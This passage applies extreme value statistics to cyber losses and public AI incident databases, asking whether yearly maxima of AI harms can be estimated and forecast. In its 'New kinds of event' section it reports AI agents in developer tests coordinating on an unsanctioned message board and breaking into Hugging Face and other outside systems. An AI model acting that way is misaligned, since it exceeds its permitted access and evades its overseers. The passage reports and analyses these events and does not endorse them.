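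Both curves fit these losses well. The ordinary GEV has a ξ of 1.38 and an AIC of 19,535. The tempered one has a ξ of 1.46, a β of about €926,000 and a slightly better AIC of 19,531. It also passes a goodness-of-fit test that the ordinary curve narrowly fails. The extra factor divides the expected number of losses above €1 million by about three and the number above €10 million by almost 50,000.

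The difference between the ordinary and tempered GEV grows when von Skarczinski and colleagues estimate the largest loss in a year across about 370,000 German organisations. They raise each fitted distribution to the power of 370,000, which treats the organisations as independent. The median largest loss is €7.5 billion with the ordinary GEV and €5.1 million with the tempered one, about 1,500 times less.

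They prefer the tempered version partly because €7.5 billion seems implausible next to other estimates of cyber losses. That objection is reasonable, but it relies on evidence from outside the survey, which provides little information about β because hardly any of its losses exceeded €1 million. They also show that multiplying β by six raises the median to €25 million, and suggest that insurers could adjust β to match their own expectations, but the result would then reflect those expectations rather than the survey data.

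The German result weakens the case for using an untempered GEV far beyond the data, because an ordinary curve with a ξ close to the IMF's gave an absurd answer. However, €5.1 million is probably too low for the whole country, because most of the organisations surveyed were small or medium-sized and a national maximum is likely to come from one of the few very large companies. The IMF's median for its average country was $58 million even in 2017.

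French police data also give a lighter tail. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz, 2022) uses complaints to the Gendarmerie, which polices rural areas and the outskirts of towns. From about 61,000 complaints with a recorded loss, the paper estimates ξ at 0.81 for losses above €10,000. At that value the mean loss is finite, although the variance is infinite, and the paper concludes that cyber risk is insurable.

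The evidence for a finite mean is less secure than this suggests. A second standard method gives a ξ of 0.96, with a reported 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.37. The formula quoted by Dacorogna and colleagues gives a much narrower interval for the roughly 2,000 losses above the threshold, about 0.92 to 1.00, but this would make the second method's result inconsistent with the first method's estimate of 0.81. The victims were also mostly individuals and small businesses, and a tail that starts at €10,000 may be a poor guide to losses of a billion.

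### More incidents or worse ones?

As with data breaches, more frequent incidents could explain part of the rise in the IMF's figures. According to the chapter, the number of cyberattacks has almost doubled since before the pandemic. If incidents had doubled between 2017 and 2021 and the distribution of their sizes had stayed the same, then with ξ at 1.32 the median yearly maximum would have risen from $58 million to about $123 million, and the ten-year level from $536 million to about $1.3 billion. The doubling would therefore account for most of the rise in the median but less than half of the rise in the ten-year level.

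Eling and colleagues found many more small losses but no clear rise in severity. They used the same Advisen database and SAS OpRisk, which lists only losses above $100,000. Losses from malicious incidents shifted upwards after 2018 in Advisen, but in SAS OpRisk they shifted downwards after 2003 and did not change again. Most of these shifts are significant only under the less strict of two tests. Their paper's introduction describes the tail of malicious incidents as getting heavier, but the detailed results for financial losses show it getting slightly lighter.

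Their estimates of the tail itself are close to ξ = 1, the border between a finite and an infinite mean. For malicious incidents, they correspond to a ξ of about 1.1 in Advisen and 1.0 in SAS, and both 95% intervals include 1. These estimates use only the largest 87 losses in Advisen and the largest 67 in SAS.

Missing data could hide a change in either direction. Of the 111,253 incidents that Eling and colleagues counted in Advisen, only 5,789 had a known financial loss. The largest loss of a year could easily be among the other 95%. Incidents also took an average of 836 days to enter the database after they were first reported, although much of this delay came from Advisen adding older cases in bulk. The IMF used the database as of February 2024, so some large losses from 2021 may still have been missing. On the other hand, the IMF notes that better reporting may explain part of the apparent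 growth in incidents.

### Losses since 2021

A direct test would compare the model with the largest loss at a single firm in each of the 13 countries for every year after 2021. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence, but it studies events that hit many firms at once and adds up the losses of all the victims. An earlier dataset lists 24 such events above $800 million in 30 years. Four of these attacks or failures occurred between 2020 and 2024: MOVEit, Change Healthcare, CDK Global and CrowdStrike.

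Four events are too few to fit a tail, so Henderson and colleagues added more than 150 smaller ones from insurance claims. They used a language model to sort the claims into isolated incidents and shared events, and found four errors when they checked 600 claims by hand. The claims don't give full economic losses, so the researchers measured each event by its number of victims, adjusted for how many claims they had from each year. All four of the billion-dollar events were among the ten largest on this measure.

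A power law was a plausible fit, and each tenfold increase in size made an event five to seven times less likely. If losses are proportional to the number of victims, this implies a ξ of about 1.2 to 1.4, a range that includes the IMF's 1.32. The fitted power law predicts an event of $100 billion to $250 billion about once in 206 years. The extended IMF curve gives similar frequencies, about once in 150 years for $100 billion and once in 300 years for $250 billion.

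The two estimates agree, but they measure different losses. Henderson and colleagues count the losses of every victim of an event, while the IMF's curve describes one firm in one country. A single firm should lose $100 billion far less often than thousands of firms combined. If the figure of 206 years is about right, the extended IMF curve overstates how often one firm would lose that much.

Their numbers can also be used to check the IMF's ten-year level. They forecast a loss of $100 billion to $250 billion from an event 100 times the largest of 2020 to 2024, so that earlier event must have cost $1 billion to $2.5 billion in total. They also assume that the largest losses come from events with more than one victim. If each of the IMF's 13 countries had a 10% chance every year of a loss above $2.49 billion at a single firm, there should have been six or seven such losses in those five years.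 That is very hard to reconcile with a largest event of at most $2.5 billion, so the IMF's ten-year level can't apply to all 13 countries. It may still be right for a country with very large losses, such as the United States, where a 10% yearly chance would produce at most one such loss in five years about 92% of the time.

Recent losses can't test the 50-year level in the same way. If $23 billion were the correct level for one country, that country would have a 90% chance of going five years without a larger loss. If such a loss were ten times rarer, the chance would be 99%. These probabilities are so close that five years without a larger loss would hardly help distinguish between the two cases.

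## The record of AI incidents: can a series of yearly maxima be built?

Public records of AI incidents contain short descriptions taken from news reports, often with a severity rating from "negligible" to "catastrophic". Unlike rain gauge readings, breach notices and insurance claims, they usually don't give a number for the size of an event. Anyone who wants to find the largest AI-enabled incident of each year, in dollars or deaths, has to get most of the sizes elsewhere.

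### Three public records

The Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database (AIID), an archive of AI incidents. Members of the public and specialists submit reports, mostly news articles, and editors decide which events qualify. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the current rules. An incident has to be a specific event that caused harm or nearly did, and the harm probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without an AI system. The AI doesn't have to be the main cause or to malfunction. For example, a scam that uses a deepfake (a fake image, video or voice made with AI) counts even if the software worked as designed.

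The guide's examples of near harm include a voice-cloning scam in which a bank employee stops the victim from transferring money. The editors normally leave out laboratory failures, forecasts, ordinary service outages and statistics that nobody can trace to particular events.

Editors add a second article about the same event, or a later lawsuit, to the existing entry. According to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the database held about 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports in October 2025. Editors may record a coordinated campaign as one incident, but may also give part of it a separate entry if that part has its own victim or date. They date an incident to when the harm occurred if they can. Otherwise they use the date of a lawsuit or news report, which could put a large incident in the wrong year.

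The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that searches news media for AI incidents. The OECD defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of AI directly or indirectly leads to harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment (quoted in Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). Unlike the AIID's definition, this one requires actual harm.

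The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify incidents from the AIID, about 1,600 of them according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* The model rates each incident on 13 types of harm, with five levels for each. The "negligible" level includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*. The ratings leave out harm that builds up across many events, such as lost jobs. The project says the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree with each other, but the study behind this comparison has not yet appeared.

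### More incidents, or larger ones?

Stanford University's yearly AI Index takes its incident counts from the AIID. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) reports the Index's count for 2023 as 149, and Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) gives 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that the OECD's monitor counted 435 incidents in a single month at the start of 2026, more than the AIID recorded in all of 2025. The count therefore depends heavily on how each organisation finds and defines incidents.

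Counts also provide little information about the size of the largest incident. Suppose the rise from 149 to 362 is real and the distribution of sizes hasn't changed. The typical yearly maximum would then be about 3.2 times larger if the shape parameter ξ is 1.32, the IMF's preferred value for cyber losses, but only a fifth larger if ξ is 0.2. If the additional entries are instead minor incidents that nobody would have reported in 2023, the maximum wouldn't change. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that raw counts depend on how readily people report incidents, how much AI is used, and how often a given amount of use causes harm.

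Serious incidents have also become more common in the record. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the number that caused at least moderate harm of several types almost doubled from 2023 to 2024, while the total number of incidents rose by 56%. But these counts would be the same whether the worst incident of 2024 cost $30 million or $3 billion.

Abraham and colleagues tried to measure severity directly, using methods from public health. Of 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles from July 2014 to February 2025, they rated 33 negligible, 39 minor, three substantial and none severe. Negligible and minor incidents therefore made up 96% of the total, but that figure describes only autonomous vehicles, not AI incidents in general.

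The ratings are also unsuited to this purpose because they don't follow physical harm, as Abraham and colleagues acknowledge. They used an existing rating of each incident's impact on national security. The three incidents rated substantial are a navigation app's directions during a wildfire, allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software, and a Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian. Fatal crashes in May 2016 and March 2018 are not among them. On this scale, the largest incident of 2021 would be the Tesla allegations, which would rank above a fatal crash.

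To look for a trend in severity, Abraham and colleagues gave a negligible incident a weight of 1, a minor one 3, a substantial one 10 and a severe one 50. A straight line fitted to the monthly counts showed no significant trend (p = 0.775). The weighted series showed a marginally significant rise (p = 0.078), which they interpret as a possible shift towards higher-impact incidents.

This is weak evidence. The weights are arbitrary, and the three substantial incidents contribute 30 of the 180 points in the whole series. If a substantial incident had a weight of 100 instead of 10, they would contribute two thirds of the points, and the trend would depend largely on when those three occurred. The comparison with flat counts is doubtful too. In a second model in the same paper, designed for counts, incidents increased by about 44% every 37 months (p = 0.007). That model is better suited to a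 series in which most months have no incidents. If the counts were rising, a rise in the weighted series is much less surprising.

### Why severity codes don't work

Fitting a GEV to the highest rating of each year would wrongly treat the ratings as quantities. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) explains this problem using the MIT tracker's data from June 2026, which covers 1,498 incidents rated from 0 to 5. The ratings put incidents in order, but the step from 2 to 3 is not necessarily equal to the step from 4 to 5.

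Fitting the GEV requires the distances between levels. Relabelling the five levels 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 would preserve their order but give a very different estimate of ξ. If each level stood for losses ten times larger than the level below, the codes would behave like logarithms of dollars. The logarithm of a heavy-tailed loss has a much lighter tail, as with the sizes of data breaches, so a fit to the codes could give ξ near zero even if the losses themselves had an infinite mean.

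The scale also stops at 5, an upper limit that doesn't reflect how bad incidents can get. In the MIT data, 10 of the 1,498 incidents have the top rating for direct financial harm. If every incident had the same chance of a 5, a year with 149 incidents would have a 63% chance of at least one, and a year with 362 would have a 91% chance. As the counts grow, the yearly maximum becomes 5 almost every time and can't rise further, however large the losses become. The extremal types theorem also doesn't apply, because the maximum of many such ratings concentrates on a single value.

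Statisticians could avoid part of this problem if each code stood for a fixed range of dollars. If level 4 always meant a loss between $100 million and $1 billion, for example, a year with a maximum of 4 would contribute G($1 billion) − G($100 million) to the likelihood, where G is the GEV for losses in dollars. This difference is the probability that the year's largest loss was somewhere in that range.

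The existing ranges are too wide for this to help much. In an expert survey that used a similar scale, MIT FutureTech defined catastrophic financial harm as $100 billion to more than $10 trillion. The tracker may use different thresholds. If it used the same ones, its ten top ratings would imply ten direct losses of at least $100 billion each, which isn't believable unless the ratings include falls in share prices.

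The AI Incident Database also hosts an older scale from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that puts actual and near harm in the same level. "Severe" includes both incidents in which a few people died and incidents in which they almost did, so someone estimating deaths would have to separate them. CSET's newer scheme distinguishes the two, but it covered only 214 of the database's more than 750 incidents when *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) described it.

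### An attempt at the series

A usable series needs amounts, but the works in this section give them for only a few incidents. None of these works was designed to find the worst incident of each year, so a year's true maximum could be much larger than the figure in the table. "No figure" means that these works don't provide one, though incidents may still have occurred.

Two incidents have a reported monetary loss. In 2019 a deepfake scam took €220,000 from a British firm, according to CSET's *Understanding AI Harms*. In 2024 an employee transferred $25 million after a video call with fake colleagues. Williams and Scurrell date this fraud to February. The IMF's chapter on cyber risk describes what is almost certainly the same fraud, but dates it to January and gives the loss as $26 million.

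For deaths, Abraham and colleagues mention the fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot in May 2016 and the crash in March 2018 in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Williams and Scurrell describe a 14-year-old who died by suicide in February 2024 after forming a dependency on an AI companion. Lawsuits allege that such chatbots contributed to deaths, so the cause is in dispute. For 2025, Mengesha and colleagues found six individual cases in the AIID of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts linked to chatbots, but they don't separate the deaths from the rest.

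The MIT data also contains a 2018 incident that harmed the passengers and crew of an aircraft. Giudici and colleagues report its rating of 4 for direct physical harm but not the number of deaths. The description fits Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX that crashed in October 2018 after an automated flight-control system repeatedly pushed its nose down. All 189 people on board died. The same system was involved in the crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, which killed 157.

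| Year | Largest loss with a figure | Most deaths, including automated flight control | Most deaths, excluding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | no figure | 1 | 1 |
| 2017 | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| 2018 | no figure | 189 | 1 |
| 2019 | €220,000 | 157 | no figure |
| 2020 | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| 2021 | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| 2022 | no figure | no figure | no figure |
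| 2023 | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| 2024 | $25 million | 1 | 1 |
| 2025 | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| 2026 | no figure | no figure | no figure |

A GEV distribution can't be fitted to the table as it stands. Two losses can't determine three parameters, and the larger is about a hundred times the smaller. Every known value in the last column is 1, so the best-fitting curve would have no spread and would put the 50-year level at one death. A search of court records, regulators' files and insurance claims would surely fill some of the gaps.

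### What counts as AI?

The choice between the last two columns changes the death toll of the worst event from 189 to 1. The system on the 737 MAX was conventional control software that responded to a faulty sensor and didn't learn from data. Many people wouldn't call it AI, but it fits the scope of the MIT data, which covers AI, "algorithmic, or automated systems". Both choices are defensible, and statistical analysis can't show which is right.

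Trading algorithms raise the same problem for losses. The AI Incident Database gives as an example of an incident a "flash crash" in which an algorithm causes billions of dollars to move between parties. The table counts a fraud victim's full loss, even though someone else gains the money. The same rule would value a flash crash at billions of dollars, far more than the $25 million fraud of 2024, although the net harm is arguably small because other traders gain much of what the losers lose. The most famous flash crash, in US shares in May 2010, was too early for the table, but another like it would dominate the series.

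Both losses in the table come from deliberate misuse, so an analyst who counted only malfunctions would have no losses left. Legal definitions can be even narrower. California's law on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". As Sidhu and colleagues summarise it, these include deaths or injuries from stolen models or loss of control, harm from catastrophic risks, and certain kinds of deception by a model. Probably nothing in the table would qualify. The EU's AI Act would include the fatal crashes, because its definition of a serious incident covers any death that an AI system's malfunction leads to, even indirectly. The fraud is harder to classify, since the deepfake software did what its users wanted.

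Hacking is the most difficult case. The 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, an American payments company, was one of four recent cyber events that each cost more than $800 million. Suppose investigators discovered that the attackers had used a language model to write some of their code. If any use of AI were enough for an attack to count, the maximum for 2024 would jump from $25 million to more than $800 million. Under the AIID's rule, the maximum would change only if the attack would probably have failed, or done much less harm, without the model. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the model, so careful editors could disagree.

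A definition that accepts any use of AI would also produce a false trend. According to Williams and Scurrell, the security company CrowdStrike observed that attacks by adversaries who use AI rose 89% in one year. If nearly all attackers use AI in a few years, the largest AI-enabled loss will be the largest cyber loss. The series would rise steeply in the meantime even if cyberattacks did no more damage than before. The AIID's rule reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because criminals who come to depend on AI will cause more harm that wouldn't have happened without it.

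### Checking the series against the method's requirements

Even a completed table would contain only ten maxima, one for each year from 2016 to 2025. By the earlier calculation, that leaves a standard error of about 0.25 on ξ. Newer kinds of incident have fewer useful years. Abraham and colleagues found almost no deepfake incidents before 2023, when the count surged, so an analyst of deepfake fraud has three complete years of data.

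The method also needs many comparable events each year, which the incident data don't easily provide. The AIID's 362 incidents in 2025 may be enough, but they have little in common. In the MIT data, 567 of 1,498 incidents involve malicious actors, 314 involve failures or limitations of AI systems, and 243 involve discrimination or toxic content. Losses from a wrongful arrest, a fake video of a politician and a car crash don't come from the same distribution. Separating the types solves that problem but leaves too few events. The 75 incidents with autonomous vehicles, for example, amount to about seven a year.

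The mix of incident types has also changed. The share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, while the share caused by a lack of capability or robustness fell. About half of all reported incidents now involve tools that generate images, video or voices. As with the rainfall at Maiquetía, a curve fitted to the pooled maxima would mainly describe whichever type of incident produced most of them.

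Missing incidents are a less serious problem for a series of maxima than for a count of all incidents, because the series needs only the worst event of each year and news coverage favours dramatic events. Abraham and colleagues compared the AIID with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing autonomous vehicles. The AIID had between zero and four incidents a month, while California had up to 22 collisions, and the monthly numbers were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.123. The AIID is therefore a poor guide to how often these cars crash, but a robotaxi crash that killed several people would almost certainly make the news.

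Financial losses can go unreported because a company that loses $200 million to a faulty model may have no reason to tell anyone. Atherton and McGregor warn that the AIID probably under-represents harm inside private organisations and over-represents wealthy countries and English-language news, and they advise against treating it as a statistical census. The column for deaths should therefore be easier to complete than the one for losses, at least for sudden accidents. Deaths that follow from many separate decisions are much harder to find. Williams and Scurrell describe allegations that an American insurer used an algorithm to deny care to elderly patients after they left hospital. If some of those patients died as a result, news reports might not connect the deaths to each other or to the algorithm.

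Mandatory reporting does not fill these gaps yet. Mengesha and colleagues found that reports under the EU's rules go to different authorities, with no duty to combine or publish them, and that California's law doesn't require public disclosure either. As of May 2026, they knew of no rules outside the EU, California and New York that required reports specifically about AI incidents. New York's rules apply only from 2027.

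The last requirement is a rule for deciding where one incident ends. The two 737 MAX crashes involved the same system and happened less than five months apart. Counted separately, they give maxima of 189 deaths for 2018 and 157 for 2019. Counted as one incident, they give 346 for 2018 and nothing for 2019. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem for AI, both when the same failure recurs and when one model harms many people or fails in many separate deployments. If a faulty model cost each of 1,000 companies $1 million, the year's largest incident could be counted as $1 million or $1 billion.

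Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts among American users, or failed to discourage them. They found two entries for 2024, with one case each, and 12 for 2025, which they estimated to contain between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Most of the 2025 cases presumably come from three entries that describe a general pattern, one of which uses a statement by OpenAI about its users. The largest entry of the year would therefore rise from one case to thousands, mainly because a company published a statistic.

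### What incident reports would need to contain

Researchers on incident reporting mostly want better data for spotting trends and finding causes. Abraham and colleagues call for mandatory reports in a standard format, with deadlines from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the mildest. They also want measures of how much each system is used, and established injury scales like those in road safety, where death is a separate category. Sidhu and colleagues compare reporting forms from the EU, the OECD and CSET. All three forms are meant to measure the severity of physical, financial and environmental harm, but they differ in which systems and causes they cover. Sidhu and colleagues also raise the option of marking each date as known, estimated or unknown, which would help assign incidents to the right year.

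CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports, and creating an agency to investigate incidents. Independent investigators would be particularly useful for yearly maxima, because the few largest events strongly affect the estimate and the first figure for a loss is often wrong.

Analysts could build a series of maxima from much less than a full census of incidents. Regulators could require a report of every incident with at least one death or a loss above, say, $10 million. Each report would need to give the amount of the loss, the date of the harm, the AI system involved and its role, and any other incidents caused by the same system. Analysts could then apply several definitions to the same data, group related incidents in more than one way, and also use the threshold method.

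The reporting threshold would have to be low enough that most years had at least one report. An early version of New York's law defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage. With that threshold, most years would probably have no reports. A year without a report would still provide some information, because its largest loss must have been below $1 billion, and it would contribute G($1 billion) to the likelihood. But ten such years would do little to determine the shape of the tail. Even with a lower threshold, a register that started in 2027 would not have ten yearly maxima until the end of 2036, unless someone reconstructed the earlier years.

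## How changing deployment moves a 30-year estimate

Suppose such a register had run for ten years and every figure in it was correct. An analyst could fit a curve to the ten annual maxima, but would still need an assumption about how AI use will change over the next 30 years. The example below shows how much that assumption matters. It leaves out missing data, disputed definitions and uncertainty about the tail, so that only the yearly number of events changes.

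### Adding up the yearly rates

We count only events that cost more than u = $100 million. Their number in year t follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ_t. Their costs have a Pareto tail, so the probability that one of them costs more than a larger amount z is (z/u)^(−1/ξ). With ξ = 1, one event in ten costs more than $1 billion and one in a hundred costs more than $10 billion.

The expected number of events above z in year t is λ_t(z/u)^(−1/ξ). A Poisson variable with mean m equals zero with probability e^(−m), so the chance that nothing in year t exceeds z is exp{−λ_t(z/u)^(−1/ξ)}. To cover N independent years, multiply the yearly probabilities, as for the design life level. The exponents add up, which gives

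P(largest event ≤ z) = exp{ −Λ(z/u)^(−1/ξ) }, where Λ = λ_1 + λ_2 + ... + λ_N.

The horizon maximum therefore depends on the yearly rates only through their sum Λ, the total number of events expected over the period. Setting the probability to one half gives the median:

z = u(Λ/ln 2)^ξ

The table shows the median size of the largest event, in billions of dollars, for ξ = 1 and a rate of one event in the first year.

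| Yearly change in the rate | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls 10% | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.94 | 1.4 |
| None | 0.43 | 0.72 | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| Rises 30% | 0.58 | 1.3 | 6.1 | 1,260 |

The assumed trend in the event rate hardly affects the estimate over three years, but it matters much more over 30. With a constant rate, the expected number of events over 30 years is 30, and the median for the largest is $4.3 billion. If the rate falls 10% a year, fewer than 10 events are expected and the median is $1.4 billion. If it rises 30% a year, about 8,700 events are expected and the median is about $1.3 trillion.

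The $1.3 trillion estimate mostly reflects the last ten years, when 93% of the expected events in the rising case occur. By year 30, about 2,000 events a year would exceed $100 million. The median would be $37 billion if the rate levelled off after ten years, and about $300 billion if it levelled off after 20. The estimate therefore depends more on how long the growth lasts than on whether the rate is growing now.

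A heavier tail increases the effect of growth, because ξ is the exponent on Λ. With ξ at 0.5, growth of 30% a year raises the 30-year median from $0.66 billion to $11 billion, a factor of 17. With ξ at 1.32, the IMF's figure for cyber losses, the same growth raises the median from $14 billion to $26 trillion, a factor of about 1,800. Growth here is much faster than the trend in the earlier river example, which mattered less than uncertainty about the tail.

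### What ten maxima show about the trend

The annual maxima would contain some evidence about the trend. If smaller events follow the same Pareto curve, so that every year has a maximum Z_t, then

ln Z_t = ln u + ξ ln λ_t + ξG_t

where G_t is random noise with a Gumbel distribution and a standard deviation of about 1.28. With ξ = 1, a rate that rises 30% a year adds ln 1.3, or 0.26, to the expected logarithm each year. A 10% fall subtracts 0.11.

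An analyst can estimate this slope by fitting a straight line to the ten logarithms. The estimate's standard error is the standard deviation of the noise divided by the square root of the sum of squared distances of the years from their average. For ten consecutive years that sum is 82.5, so the standard error is 1.28/√82.5, or about 0.14. A slope of 0.26 is 1.86 standard errors from zero, below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. The slope for the 10% fall is less than one standard error from zero. With ten maxima, an analyst has a fair chance of distinguishing the rising rate from the falling one, since their slopes are 2.6 standard errors apart, but not of distinguishing either from a constant rate.

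Maximum likelihood would do a little better because it uses the known shape of the noise. It brings the standard error down to about 0.11, at least in large samples, so a 30% rise would often be significant. But the estimate would still be too imprecise for forecasting. For a fitted slope of 0.26, the 95% interval would run from about 5% to 61% growth a year. If those rates lasted for 30 years, the median largest event would be $9 billion at the lower end and about $400 trillion at the upper end, more than three times the world's yearly output.

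Counting smaller events gives a much more precise trend. With ξ = 1, there are ten times as many events above $10 million as above $100 million. With about ten events a year for ten years, the standard error of the yearly trend in their number is about 0.035, so a rise of 30% a year would be obvious. This works only if small and large events become more common at the same pace and the share of events recorded in the register stays the same, which isn't true of public incident counts.

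### More use

The constructed example treats deployment as a single number, but deployment can change the yearly maxima in several ways. The simplest is exposure. If people use AI more and each use carries the same risk, λ_t grows in proportion to use.

The best available measurements suggest that the risk per use has fallen. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) compares an index of incidents involving generative and other advanced AI with an index of its use. The incident index averages reports in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. The usage index averages user numbers, messages, text processed, and business spending on model access. From 2023 to 2025, incidents grew 3.8-fold (about 100% a year) and use grew 19-fold (about 350% a year), so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

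The direction of this result is fairly secure, because the ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions in which Trout and colleagues removed one or two data series at a time. The size of the fall is much less certain, because there are only three yearly points and some series have no figure for 2023. The incident index also mixes actual harm with allegations in lawsuits and with misuse that companies stopped, so better detection by a company raises it. On the other hand, the researchers suspect that a growing share of incidents goes unreported in the news, which would exaggerate the fall. In their only comparison within a single company, the fall was much smaller. OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 while daily messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by about an eighth.

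Neither index measures events above $100 million. If better models mainly prevent everyday errors, total incidents per use could fall by 80% while the largest losses per use stayed the same. The researchers accept that the ratio doesn't show how losses are distributed.

### Larger harm per event

Harm per event can grow even if the number of events doesn't. If every loss becomes s times larger, the largest one does too. With ξ = 1, this has the same effect on the maxima as s times as many events, so no analysis of the maxima alone can distinguish larger losses from more frequent ones. With ξ = 0.5, doubling every loss doubles the maximum, while doubling the number of events raises it by only 41%.

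There are good reasons to expect larger losses. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of task that AI agents can finish without human help doubles roughly every four months, and agents now place orders, move money and change software. Reliability is improving more slowly than capability. Three providers supply the underlying models for more than 80% of deployments, so one defect can reach many businesses at once. When a defect is shared in this way, more use makes each event larger instead of making events more frequent.

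The evidence from actual losses is thinner. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, which the airline later had to honour. In 2025 a solar company in Minnesota was suing Google, alleging that false claims in its AI search feature had cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Several families have brought wrongful-death suits against AI companies. Trout and colleagues take cases like these as a sign that the worst incidents are getting worse. But as with data breaches, the growing number of incidents alone would explain some of the increase, and some of these losses are still only alleged.

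### New kinds of event

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 joined the attack. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

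No earlier year contains an event of this kind, so a curve fitted to the maxima up to 2025 would have had no data on it. The usual measures of exposure would not have covered it either, because the agents were running in their developers' own tests, not serving customers. A break-in that caused little financial damage might not be the largest loss of its year, in which case it would leave the series of maxima unchanged even though it revealed a new way for large losses to happen.

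In an extension of the constructed example, the original events stay at a constant one a year with ξ = 1, and a new kind of event begins in year 11. The new kind exceeds $100 million only once in ten years on average but has a heavier tail, with ξ = 2. A record of the first ten years would contain none of these new events, and the following 20 years would contain about two. They would raise the median 30-year maximum from $4.3 billion to $6.7 billion. They would have a larger effect on the rare outcomes that planners most want to estimate, raising the level with a 10% chance of being exceeded from $28 billion to $83 billion.

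*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) gives a theoretical model of such a change. A quantity α, which might represent computing power or the strength of attacks on a system, varies at random around a critical threshold. Below the threshold the loss is zero, and above it the system jumps to a new state where losses could be enormous. The chance of a very large loss then depends on the chance of crossing the threshold. Data from years without a crossing would contain almost no information about the losses above it.

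No data support the model, and its main theorem combines two incompatible cases. In one, the loss is greatest just past the threshold, and a Pareto tail follows if α varies smoothly there. In the other, the loss grows with distance from the threshold, and the tail is heavy only if α can take very large values. Perrier suggests monitoring a quantity like α and keeping it well below its critical value, but does not specify what α would be for a real AI system.

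### Safeguards, delays and regulation

Other changes lower the risk, so a forecast that includes only growth will be too high. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in software, so that defenders could repair their systems first. National security concerns later delayed or blocked some wider releases, according to Trout and colleagues.

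In the rising case of the constructed example, holding the rate level for one year and then resuming growth lowers the 30-year median from $1.26 trillion to $0.97 trillion. This $0.29 trillion reduction is small compared with the differences in the first table. A delay lowers the median further if people use the time to remove the danger, as Anthropic intended, because this reduces the later rates as well as postponing them.

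Older technologies show how quickly sustained safety work can reduce risk. Deaths from anaesthesia fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, or about 11% a year over 20 years. Trout and colleagues credit much of this to insurers and doctors who studied past claims together. American workplace injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, or about 4% a year, after the law clarified employers' liability and required insurance for injured workers. Better technology also contributed, so regulation explains only part of the decline.

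These are falls in the risk per patient or worker, and total harm can still rise if use grows faster. If AI use grew 30% a year and the risk per use fell 10% a year, the rate of events would rise 17% a year. The 30-year median would be $93 billion, below $1.3 trillion but more than 20 times the figure for a constant rate.

Safeguards can also change the tail. In anaesthesia, the share of malpractice claims for death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32% between the 1970s and the 1990s. AI safeguards could instead make severe incidents a larger share of the total if they stop common misuse but fail in unusual situations. The number of incidents would then fall much faster than the size of the largest.

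### Dividing by exposure

An obvious way to account for changing deployment is to divide the number of serious events by the amount of use, as road-safety analysts divide deaths by miles driven. The analyst then assumes that this rate stays constant and multiplies it by a forecast of use.

From 2023 to 2025, use grew 19-fold, while incidents grew 3.8-fold. A 2023 forecast that assumed constant incidents per use would therefore have been five times too high by 2025, even if it had predicted the growth in use perfectly. Incidents grew roughly in proportion to use raised to the power 0.45, a little slower than its square root. That power comes from only three noisy yearly points, so there is no good reason to expect it to stay the same.

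Dividing each year's maximum loss by that year's use is also usually wrong. If the number of events is proportional to use, the largest loss grows in proportion to use raised to the power ξ, so division is correct only when ξ is 1 and overcorrects when ξ is smaller.

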